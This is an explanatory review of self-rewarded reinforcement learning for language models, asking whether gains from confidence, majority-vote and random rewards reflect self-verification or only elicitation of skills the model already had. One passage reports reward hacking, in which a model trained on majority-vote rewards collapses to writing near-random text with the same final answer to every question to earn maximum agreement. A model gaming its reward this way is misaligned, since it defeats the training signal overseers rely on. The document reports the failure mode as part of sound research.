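# How to test whether a self-rewarded language model verifies its answers or only brings out skills it already had

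## Self-rewarded training and the two explanations of its gains

Self-rewarded training improves a language model without human marking or known solutions. The model writes several answers to a question, a score computed from its own outputs ranks them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Its appeal is mostly lower cost. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that rewards based on checked answers need expert solutions in mathematics and thorough test suites in programming, and for problems beyond human expertise there may be no answer key.

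Self-rewarded training often raises scores on maths tests considerably, sometimes about as much as training with rewards based on the correct answers. The reason for the gain is less clear, because Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards can raise one model's score nearly as much as correct ones. The gain might come from the model checking its work, or from training that would have helped almost regardless of which answers were rewarded.

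### Training on a group of answers

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to one question, with some randomness so that they differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, Zhao and colleagues 7.
2. A reward function gives each answer a number.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
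4. An update to the model's weights makes the above-average answers more probable and the below-average ones less so. A cap on the size of each step, and usually a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, keep the change small.

If three of ten answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of about +1.5 and each wrong one about −0.65. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's score, so if a right answer contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too.

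The numbers in step 3 depend only on differences in reward within the group. If all ten answers earn the same reward, every number is zero and the question has no effect on the weights, apart from the drift penalty. The procedure doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so the other three steps run unchanged if a number the model produced itself replaces the answer key.

### Pass@1, pass@k and the majority vote

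Suppose three of a model's ten sampled answers to a problem are correct. Pass@1, the chance that a single sample is correct, is 0.3. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten samples, 21 include none of the three correct ones, so pass@5 is 231/252, or about 0.92. When pass@k is high and pass@1 is low, the model can reach the right answer but usually doesn't.

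The majority vote selects the most common final answer in the group. (Strictly this is a plurality, as Zhao and colleagues note, since the winner needn't have more than half the votes.) Whether that answer is correct here depends on how the seven wrong samples are distributed. If they are two 48s, two 72s and three answers that appear once each, 60 wins with three votes, but if four of them are 48, then 48 wins. Pass@1 and pass@5 are the same in both cases.

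### Where the reward comes from

Self-produced rewards come from the model's confidence, from agreement among its samples, or from asking the model outright whether an answer is correct.

The simplest measure of confidence is entropy. At each position, a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and the entropy $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$ is low when one token has nearly all of the probability. A 90/10 split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.33, while an even split has an entropy of 0.69. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards each answer with the negative of its average entropy. Zhao and colleagues use a related measure called self-certainty, which is how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary (a KL divergence, averaged over the answer). Training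 with self-certainty as the only reward raised the score of the small open model Qwen2.5-3B from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training on true answers instead raised it to 63.6%.

The case for confidence rewards is that confident answers are more often right. But GRPO compares answers to the same question. If a model's confidence reflects only how hard the question is, it will track accuracy across a whole test but won't help pick among ten answers to one problem. Zhao and colleagues cite more relevant evidence from earlier work, which successfully used self-certainty to pick good answers from several candidates.

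*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), bases the reward on agreement among a model's own answers. The model writes 64 answers to a question, a program extracts the final results, and the most common result stands in for the true answer. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students, without showing it the solutions. Its pass@1 on those same problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

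In the ten-sample example, this reward matches the reward an answer key would give when the wrong answers are scattered. But when four samples agree on the wrong answer 48, each of them gets +1.2 and each correct 60 gets −0.8, so the update makes the correct answer less likely, along with every other answer except 48.

The third source is a prompted judgement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version, Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024), in which one model writes and scores the candidates, then trains on pairs of the best and worst. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a newer, very plain version as a baseline. It gives a frozen copy of the untrained model the question, the evidence and one proposed answer, without the other options, and asks whether that answer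 is correct. "Yes" scores 1, and anything else scores 0. *RLSR* (2025) applies self-judging to integration problems and to Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to hit a target.

There is some disagreement about whether prompted judgement belongs with the other two. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as an external reward, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding one. That seems fair for Countdown, where checking means working out one sum, but it's less clear for a problem where checking means solving it again. Either way, the same weights produce both the judgement and the answer, so the question of what produced a gain applies here too.

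### What could produce a gain

One explanation is self-verification, meaning that the reward separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's existing preference among those answers did, and training used that extra information. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) apply this explanation even to majority voting. They argue that a vote over many samples is more accurate than a single sample, so the model can learn from a better judgement than its typical answer.

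The other explanation is elicitation, which means that the model already had the skill and training made it show up more reliably. This can happen in several ways, which require different tests.

Format repair is the least interesting kind of elicitation. Zhao and colleagues' smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solved 0.2% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K before training, because it mostly produced repetitive text, and 71.1% afterwards. It probably stopped repeating itself rather than learning arithmetic from its own confidence. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested for format repair by training the same models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was in the required format. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on MATH500, the format reward alone raised accuracy from 83.4% to 87.3%, and the entropy reward raised it to 88.2%, so format could account for most of that gain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct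 on AIME, the format reward raised accuracy from 11.0% to 15.6%, and the entropy reward raised it to 27.0%. They conclude that the model is learning to think through difficult problems. The comparison does show that format repair doesn't explain the whole gain, at least on AIME, which has only 30 problems, but it doesn't rule out the other kinds of elicitation.

One of these is recall. Old competition problems and their solutions are on the public web, so a model may have memorized an answer in pretraining but produce it only occasionally. If training makes that answer more frequent, the test results look the same as if the model's reasoning had improved. This is most concerning in experiments that train and test on the same published problems, as TTRL does.

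The other explanation is sharpening, which moves probability towards answers the model already favours, whether right or wrong. Researchers suspected that reinforcement learning mostly does this before the current self-rewarded methods appeared. *DeepSeekMath* used a reward model trained on correctness, not a self-produced reward, and still found that reinforcement learning raised majority-vote accuracy but left pass@k unchanged. The paper's tentative interpretation was that training made correct answers already among the model's samples more likely. Sharpening can also strengthen habits, such as a style of working that happens to suit the test.

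To study sharpening, He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems with an entropy-type reward and tracked its most likely answer. On 22 problems, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two corrected cases, the most likely answer was wrong at the start, while the sample with the highest confidence reward was usually right. Confidence therefore carried information that the most likely answer lacked, which hints at verification, but only on two of the 25 problems.

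TTRL shows how hard it can be to distinguish the two explanations by scores alone. If training only concentrated probability on the answer the model initially favoured for each question, average accuracy should not exceed the untrained model's majority-vote accuracy. Zuo and colleagues found that it did so by more than 20 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a set of American high-school contest problems. This is probably evidence of something beyond sharpening, but not necessarily of verification. Before training, the same model scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500, below its 36.3% on the middle level, and its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens under a limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2% on those problems with answers averaging 624 tokens. The untrained model was presumably losing points on easy problems for reasons other than mathematics. Zuo and colleagues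 use these figures to show that gains shrink as problems get harder, but the figures also suggest that training did a good deal of format repair. A majority vote over rambling, unfinished answers would understate what the model could already do.

Zuo and colleagues attribute the success on AIME to what they call a "Lucky Hit". Early in training, the majority answer was right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct, because most wrong answers also differed from the wrong majority answer and so correctly earned a 0. The 92% is less impressive given that pass@1 was 12.9%, since a rule that gave every answer a 0 would be correct about 87% of the time. And whenever the majority answer is wrong, every sample that earns a 1 is wrong.

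### When the model is confidently wrong

Which explanation holds may not matter to someone who only wants a higher score on familiar kinds of problem, since tripling pass@1 is useful even if the model already had the skill. It matters when the plan is to keep training where no labels exist, the setting that motivates much of this research. Elicitation helps there only as long as the answers the model gives most often tend to be right. Only a reward that detects errors can be expected to keep working on questions where the model is confidently wrong.

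In the clustered example, the four 48s earn the reward, so 48 becomes more common and the next vote is more lopsided. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop, in which a popular wrong answer gains vote share round after round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that such majorities can reflect a systematic bias, especially on complex tasks, and in that case drawing more samples won't help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the field lacks a formal account of when a majority vote can be trusted.

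Shafayat and colleagues found that majority-vote training on about 17,000 maths problems at first kept pace with training on true answers. After some 400 to 600 steps, accuracy on held-out tests began to fall while the self-assigned reward jumped. The model had started to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to every question. Giving the same answer every time produces perfect agreement, which earns the maximum reward.

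A prompted judgement could in principle avoid this, since "No" to 48 and "Yes" to 60 would reverse the vote's training signal. But the judge may well make the same mistake that produced the 48s. *S3Gym* (2026) compared agents' scores for their own moves with the rewards their environments gave, and found the self-judgements only partially reliable. They were more reliable when a move had an immediately visible consequence than when the reward depended on hidden dynamics or an opponent's strategy.

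## What theory predicts if the model only sharpens

A model that trains on its own outputs receives no new facts about a problem, so any improvement must come from something already in its weights. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this could be the probabilities the model assigns to responses. A language model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response is much harder (in the worst case NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently). The model may therefore assign the right response the highest probability and still rarely write it.

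Choosing the most likely option at each step ("greedy decoding") can miss the most likely full response. Suppose a model starts a two-step response with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, no continuation has more than a 30% chance, while after B one continuation has a 90% chance. Greedy decoding chooses A, so its response has a probability of at most 0.18, while the most likely response starting with B has a probability of 0.36.

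Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. In most of their theory, this score is the log-probability of the whole response. They analyse two ways of training on it. The first samples N responses to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the most probable one. The second is reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. Its exact optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$. With β = 1, this squares each response's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

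This definition doesn't include correctness, so sharpening helps only if probable responses tend to be right, which has to be tested. Huang and colleagues found that choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks. On competition maths, they also found that right responses from Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, had noticeably higher log-probabilities than wrong ones. This comparison pools responses to different problems, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

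The theory also implies a limit on what sampling can recover. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the most probable response. They prove that, for worst-case families of models, the number of samples needed grows with this coefficient. If the most probable response typically has a probability of one in a thousand, the coefficient is around a thousand. Plain sampling can't reinforce a response it never produces, though deliberate exploration can avoid the bound under extra assumptions.

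### Majority voting as repeated reweighting

He and colleagues derive a similar result for the majority-vote reward. They start from the standard objective for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second penalizes distance from a reference model, with β setting the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

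Because the majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, responses ending in the majority answer get multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$ and all the others by 1. If the majority answer starts with a share p of the probability, a full update takes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

It's easier to follow in odds: each full update multiplies p/(1 − p) by $e^{1/\beta}$.

Suppose β = 1 and a question has three answers with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first update multiplies 0.5 by 2.72 to give 1.36, which brings the total to 1.86 and the top answer's share to about 0.73. A second update raises that share to 0.88. If the top answer is right, accuracy on this question rises from 50% to 88%. If the 0.3 answer is right, its share falls to about 0.16 and then to about 0.07.

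The convergence theorem of He and colleagues extends this to many rounds. The share of the initial majority answer approaches 1 geometrically, and with full updates the combined share of all other answers is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round, or about 0.37 here. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar, earlier proposition that the probability of the most likely response goes to 1, and that reward hacking follows if that response is wrong.

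So pure sharpening can produce a large average gain. Suppose a test has 100 questions with these same shares. The favourite is right on 60, and the 0.3 answer is right on the other 40. Average accuracy starts at 42%, reaches about 56% after two updates and levels off at 60%, which is the accuracy the untrained model would get by majority vote. But accuracy on the 40 questions with a wrong favourite falls from 30% to zero.

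### Where the assumptions may fail

The theorem requires the majority answer to stay the same throughout training. He et al. checked this on four MATH-500 problems, training on each separately with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed over 50 steps, and its share rose from 7–15% to over 98%. But their ordinary training runs use only 8 samples. If three answers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and ties are broken at random, a vote of eight samples picks the most common answer only about 68% of the time and the second most common about 23%.

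An early lucky win can decide the outcome because it raises that answer's odds in the next vote. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models majority-vote training as a race between the leading answers in which the winner is often fixed early. An answer that starts with probability 0.3 falls to about 0.25 on average after one full update on a vote of eight, but it will sometimes win. Sharpening alone can therefore turn a few wrong answers into right ones, so an experiment needs repeated runs to tell luck from checking.

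*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the majority answer in a particular sample from the population majority, the answer that would win with unlimited samples. Drawing more samples removes only chance differences between the two. When only two answers are possible, the population majority is wrong whenever the model is right less than half the time.

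The other assumption is effective learning. In the theorem's main statement, this means only that the majority share rises at every step, but a share that rises by ever smaller amounts can level off below 1. The proof uses a stronger condition, that every step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full update.

The derivation also treats the current model as the new reference in each round, but in practice the drift penalty usually compares the model with a fixed copy. With a fixed copy and β = 1, the probability of the top answer in the example would stop rising at 0.73. This probably matters little at realistic settings, since Shafayat and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which would make the ceiling indistinguishable from 1. Real training approaches that ceiling in many small steps.

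A more serious gap is that the theorem considers one question at a time, while real training changes weights that all questions share. When Shafayat and colleagues' model began giving the same final answer to everything, the majority answer must have changed on most questions, so the stability assumption had failed. In a check by He and colleagues, the rewards for 1,024 prompts were computed once and then used for 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, as predicted, but accuracy on three separate contests fell to zero, which a one-question theory can't predict. Training on some questions can also improve answers to others. In another of their experiments, the model trained on problems whose high-reward answers were mostly wrong, yet its answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. The theory's predictions are therefore most reliable for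 the questions used in training.

The theorem is also less general than the claim that all intrinsic rewards sharpen the model. He and colleagues sketch a proof that extends the argument to other rewards, but it requires more probable responses to earn higher rewards. They acknowledge that self-certainty doesn't meet this condition. Rewards that average log-probability over tokens don't strictly meet it either. A 100-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token is far less probable than a 10-token response at 0.8 per token, yet it earns the higher reward. Models have sharpened in experiments with these rewards, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

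### The same question with a verifier

If the vote is replaced with a judge that accepts right answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. With β = 1, a full update multiplies their probabilities by 2.23 and 1.22 before rescaling. A right answer that starts at 0.3 rises to about 0.44 after the first update, overtaking the wrong favourite, which falls to 0.40. After the second update, the right answer reaches about 0.59.

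| Reward | Favourite answer | Right answer's share at the start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Right | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 80/20 verifier | Right | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Majority vote | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 80/20 verifier | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

When the model's most common answer is wrong, accuracy should fall if the model only sharpens and rise if it verifies. When that answer is right, accuracy should rise in both cases, and faster with majority voting than with this fairly noisy judge. A test made up mostly of questions where the most common answer is right could therefore make sharpening look like the better method.

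*Rate or Fate?* (2026) generalizes the verifier result using Youden's index J, the rate at which a verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here, J is 0.6. In the paper's model, training eliminates wrong answers when J is above zero, has no systematic effect when J is zero, and makes wrong answers dominate when J is below zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains why J matters. If the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, subtracting the group's average reward removes the effect of a constant false-positive rate and leaves a learning signal proportional to J.

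Majority voting breaks that condition because all its mistaken rewards go to one wrong answer. When the favourite answer to a question is right, the vote is a perfect verifier, with a J of 1. When the favourite is wrong, the vote rejects every right answer and accepts five-sevenths of the wrong ones, for a J of about −0.71. Pooled over the 100-question test, J is about +0.37, and this positive value hides the 40 questions where training makes things worse. In controlled simulations with error patterns set by hand, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic verifier errors could stall or ruin training in ways that neither the overall error rate nor J predicted.

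High overall reward accuracy can hide the same problem in real training. *TRUER* (2026) audited majority-vote training on MATH500 and found that about 94% of the rewards were correct, a share that did not consistently improve during training. Near the end of training, 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong responses. The audit also found correct answers among the outvoted samples.

### A working criterion

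The opposite signs suggest a criterion for reading experiments, though it's a working convention and not an agreed definition: **the reward must carry information about correctness after one conditions on how probable the model already finds the answer.** In symbols, let R be the reward, let C be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let s stand for the untrained model's shares for that answer and its rivals. The criterion is then

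$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid C=1, s] > \mathbb{E}[R \mid C=0, s].$$

The comparison also has to hold the rival answers' shares fixed. An answer with a 0.3 share wins the vote when the other answers are scattered and loses when one of them has a 0.5 share. If the winners are right more often, the vote will seem informative among answers with a 0.3 share, but that information was already in the shares. Once the rivals' shares are fixed too, only sampling luck can change the vote. The 80/20 verifier passes this test easily because, even among answers with a 0.3 share facing a rival with 0.5, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones.

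Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a weaker condition in *Mind the Gap*. They apply the same exponential reweighting to any score a model gives its own responses, and note that this must improve accuracy if the resulting weight correlates positively with correctness on every prompt. Requiring the correlation on every prompt prevents an average over questions from hiding failures, but majority voting also meets the condition on every question where the model's most common answer is correct. Distinguishing checking from a preference that happened to be right therefore requires conditioning on each answer's share of the samples.

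Applying the criterion requires enough samples to estimate the answer shares and an answer key, which is used only for the analysis. If a reward passes, it could have taught the model something, but the gain might still have come from fixing the format of the model's answers. The test also has hard cases, such as when two answers have the same share but the model reaches one by a single confident derivation and the other by thirty different routes. The probability of a whole response may then contain information that the answer shares don't.

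*CoRE* (2026) tries to use information of this kind. It scores each group of matching answers by its size and by the coherence and confidence of its responses. The ordinary vote is a special case. Suppose five samples agree on a wrong answer and three on the right one. Under CoRE's simplest conditions, the smaller group wins if its internal coherence is more than twice that of the larger group, since (5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 2. If coherence tracks correctness on questions like this, the reward would meet the criterion even though the model never explicitly checked an answer.

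### Whether agreement counts as verification

Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from the word "verification". Huang and colleagues call the model "its own verifier" and call computing a response's likelihood "verification". By that definition, sharpening is a kind of self-verification, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two produced a gain. We can still test whether the responses to which the model assigns high likelihood are correct.

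Shafayat and colleagues call agreement among samples an "intrinsic verification criterion". By their definition, majority voting shows a positive generation–verification gap whenever the vote is more accurate than the average single sample. The 100-question test meets this definition because the vote is 60% accurate and the average sample 42%, even though training on the vote pushes the model away from the right answer on 40 of the questions. Their definition is useful for judging whether a signal is good enough to raise average accuracy, but less useful for predicting what will happen on questions where the model is confidently wrong.

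He et al. instead classify prompted self-checks as external rewards, alongside compilers and proof checkers. That classification alone doesn't establish that a prompted check avoids the limits of confidence and voting. For example, a judge might accept each of three answers exactly as often as the model produces it, at rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the second answer is right, one update lowers its probability from 0.30 to about 0.27, so the reward still sharpens the model even though it comes from a separate prompt.

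The definition of verification determines which gains count as verification, and it can change a paper's headline. Experiments can still test the two accounts without an agreed definition, because the definition doesn't affect whether the right answer's share rises or falls when the model's favourite answer is wrong.

### What each account predicts

A coin-toss reward gives every answer the same average reward, so the reweighting formula predicts no systematic change. If coin-toss rewards do raise scores, the gain must come from something outside the formula, such as format repair or a quirk of the update rule, and it would still count as elicitation.

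Verification also can't help with problems the model never solves, because reweighting multiplies existing probabilities, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero however good the judge is. The verification and sharpening accounts predict different results when the right answer is rare but possible. With the 80/20 verifier and β = 1, a right answer that starts at 1% would pass 50% after eight full updates. If the reward came from a stable vote for another answer, the right answer's probability would keep shrinking.

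| Design | If training only elicits existing skill | If the reward verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Random or wrong rewards | Much of the gain may survive | Most of the gain disappears, and reversed judgements lower accuracy |
| Self-judgement against majority vote and true labels | Self-judgement does no better than the vote when the favourite is wrong | Self-judgement raises right answers that the vote suppresses |
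| Unseen problems and fair baselines | Little gain beyond the untrained model's majority vote, once format is repaired | Gains beyond that baseline, including on questions with a wrong favourite |
| Problems the untrained model fails in many attempts | Little or no progress | Progress once right answers occasionally appear |
| Direct measurement of checking | Judgements add nothing once answer shares are matched | Judgements still separate right from wrong |
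| Evidence from inside the model | Signals behind the judgement track confidence or familiarity | Signals behind the judgement track correctness, and disrupting them impairs checking |

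## Training on random or wrong rewards

Training on random rewards shows how much a model improves when the reward gives no information about which answers are correct. The cause of that improvement could also be raising scores in self-rewarded training. Shao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind.

### Five rewards on the same model

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized for maths, with GRPO on a large set of maths problems and changed only the reward between runs. They sampled 16 answers per problem and applied no penalty for drifting from the original model. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table gives the gains after 300 steps.

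| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True label | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from true labels. Changing the probability of a reward to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 hardly mattered, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, fewer than 2% of the groups contain a rewarded answer, and the rest leave the weights unchanged. A probability of zero produced no gain, as expected.

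On the 2024 AIME, random and wrong-label rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true labels. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' knowledge cutoffs, true labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This difference is one reason to suspect contamination, where the models had already seen the older problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) investigates this possibility.

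Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment on nine other models. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, every reward except the random one clearly helped. On two versions of OLMo2, a model with open training data, only true labels gave significant gains. Spurious rewards mostly left the Llama models' scores about the same or lowered them. TTRL, the majority-vote method described earlier, also gave strong gains on Qwen models and often none on others. Model size mattered too, as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 steps to benefit from random rewards and gained only 4.9 points on AMC, another set of contest problems.

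The starting score may be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include the paper on this experiment in a list of those whose reported scores differ from official or standardized evaluations.

### Code that never runs

Part of the gain comes from an unusual habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often solves a problem by writing a Python program and predicting its output, although it cannot run code. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, predicted the output as 10.816653826391969 and correctly answered 3√13.

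Before training, 65% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained Python. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it about 28%. (Shao and colleagues also give 35% for answers without code, but 28% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If both success rates had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised accuracy from 49.4% to about 59.5%, which is roughly half of the observed gain. In the paper's own breakdown, averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from plain language to code.

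To test whether code was a cause of the gains, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also tried withholding the reward from any answer that contained Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-label reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller one on harder tests, so code can't be the whole explanation. Training can also change how much a model repeats itself.

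Writing code doesn't help every model. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, used code in 92.2% of its answers, but it was right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without it. Almost all of its improvement came from problems where it stopped writing code. The wrong-label reward also produced that change, which suggests the reward contains some useful information.

Shao and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. Many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so matching one takes reasoning that is mostly sound. An answer also has to be complete and readable to match a label, so the reward doubles as a format reward. The theory in the previous section predicts that wrong labels will suppress right answers on the training questions, but the test questions here were different, and better reasoning and formatting can carry over to them. A coin toss is a safer control than wrong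 labels when the reward should contain no information about correctness.

### Whether clipping explains the gain

None of this explains why random rewards would increase the use of code, since they should encourage and discourage it equally on average. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping, GRPO's cap on the size of each step, prevents the two effects from cancelling out.

The mechanism depends on reusing answers, and the training program made eight updates with each batch. At each update, the program divides each token's current probability by its probability when the answer was written. If the answer has a positive score, the update stops raising the token's probability once this ratio passes 1.2. If the score is negative, the update stops lowering the probability once the ratio falls below 0.8.

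With random rewards, positive and negative scores balance while the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, only negative scores still affect the token, so training lowers its probability. Below 0.8, only positive scores do, so training raises it.

Clipping treats common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to pass the upper limit, which is impossible, so it can get the extra upward push but never the downward one. A token with a probability of 0.02 gets the downward push as soon as it passes 0.024. Over many updates, clipping should therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes code.

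When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the average token probability stopped rising and random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. But two of their three ways of removing it also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, which could itself reduce the gain. The third only switched clipping off. Its results varied widely between seeds (the starting points for a run's random choices), and some runs reached high accuracy.

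Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping is too weak to explain the gain. They trained the same model with nearly the same settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The prompt may partly explain the disagreement. They used their training library's default prompt, and Shao and colleagues had found that even meaningless placeholder text could raise this model's score.

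They also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This does not rule out the clipping account, because the calculation compares absolute sizes, and with random rewards the ordinary signal is noise that averages to zero. The accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, while a correction that always pointed the same way would grow in proportion to the number of updates. If it were 17 times smaller than the noise, it would catch up after about 17², or roughly 290, updates, and Shao's runs had 2,400. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against the clipping account.

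*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains in a set of 55 runs where no token's ratio left the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping was never triggered. Clipping may still make gains more likely or more stable in some setups. Shao and colleagues kept it as their explanation when they revised their paper in February 2026.

### Entropy and model strength

Chen and colleagues describe a different role for clipping. In their random-reward runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and could rise without it. Accuracy improved in some runs with clipping and some without, so the gain can't come from the model becoming more confident. Becoming more confident can also do harm. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME contests, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement, while two stronger models made steady early gains.

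One of those was a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. So the failures that Shao and colleagues reported on Llama don't extend to every model built on Llama.

Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are right. With true rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.75, so each right answer ends up 0.25 above it, for a total advantage of 3. The damage is the part of this advantage that random rewards fail to deliver. For $n_c$ right answers in a group of G, its expected value is

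$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

For 12 right answers out of 16 this is also 3. On average, random rewards lose the whole advantage, whatever the number of right answers. The formula can explain why a strong model has less to lose and why its scores fluctuate less, but it contains no average push towards right answers. It is also symmetrical, so the expected damage is the same for a model with 4 right answers as for one with 12. A further theorem breaks this symmetry by separating rewarded wrong answers from unrewarded right ones, but the theory is still better at explaining why some models avoid harm than why any improve.

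### The same answers and rewards, two different models

Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the sampled answers could account for the difference. They took two saved versions (checkpoints) of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from early in mid-training, the next stage, which used a more selective mix of data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic word problems. Mao's team assigned coin-toss rewards to the answers and then trained both checkpoints on both sets. Within a set, both checkpoints saw the same answers with the same rewards, including the wrong answers rewarded by chance. The researchers ran each combination of checkpoint and answer set 16 times.

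| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Mean gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoint | Pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both sets, so the state of the model matters as well as the answers it trains on. But the best runs are misleading. The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 runs in its group gained only about 0.4 points on average, so that one run accounts for nearly all of the group's mean gain of 4.5 points.

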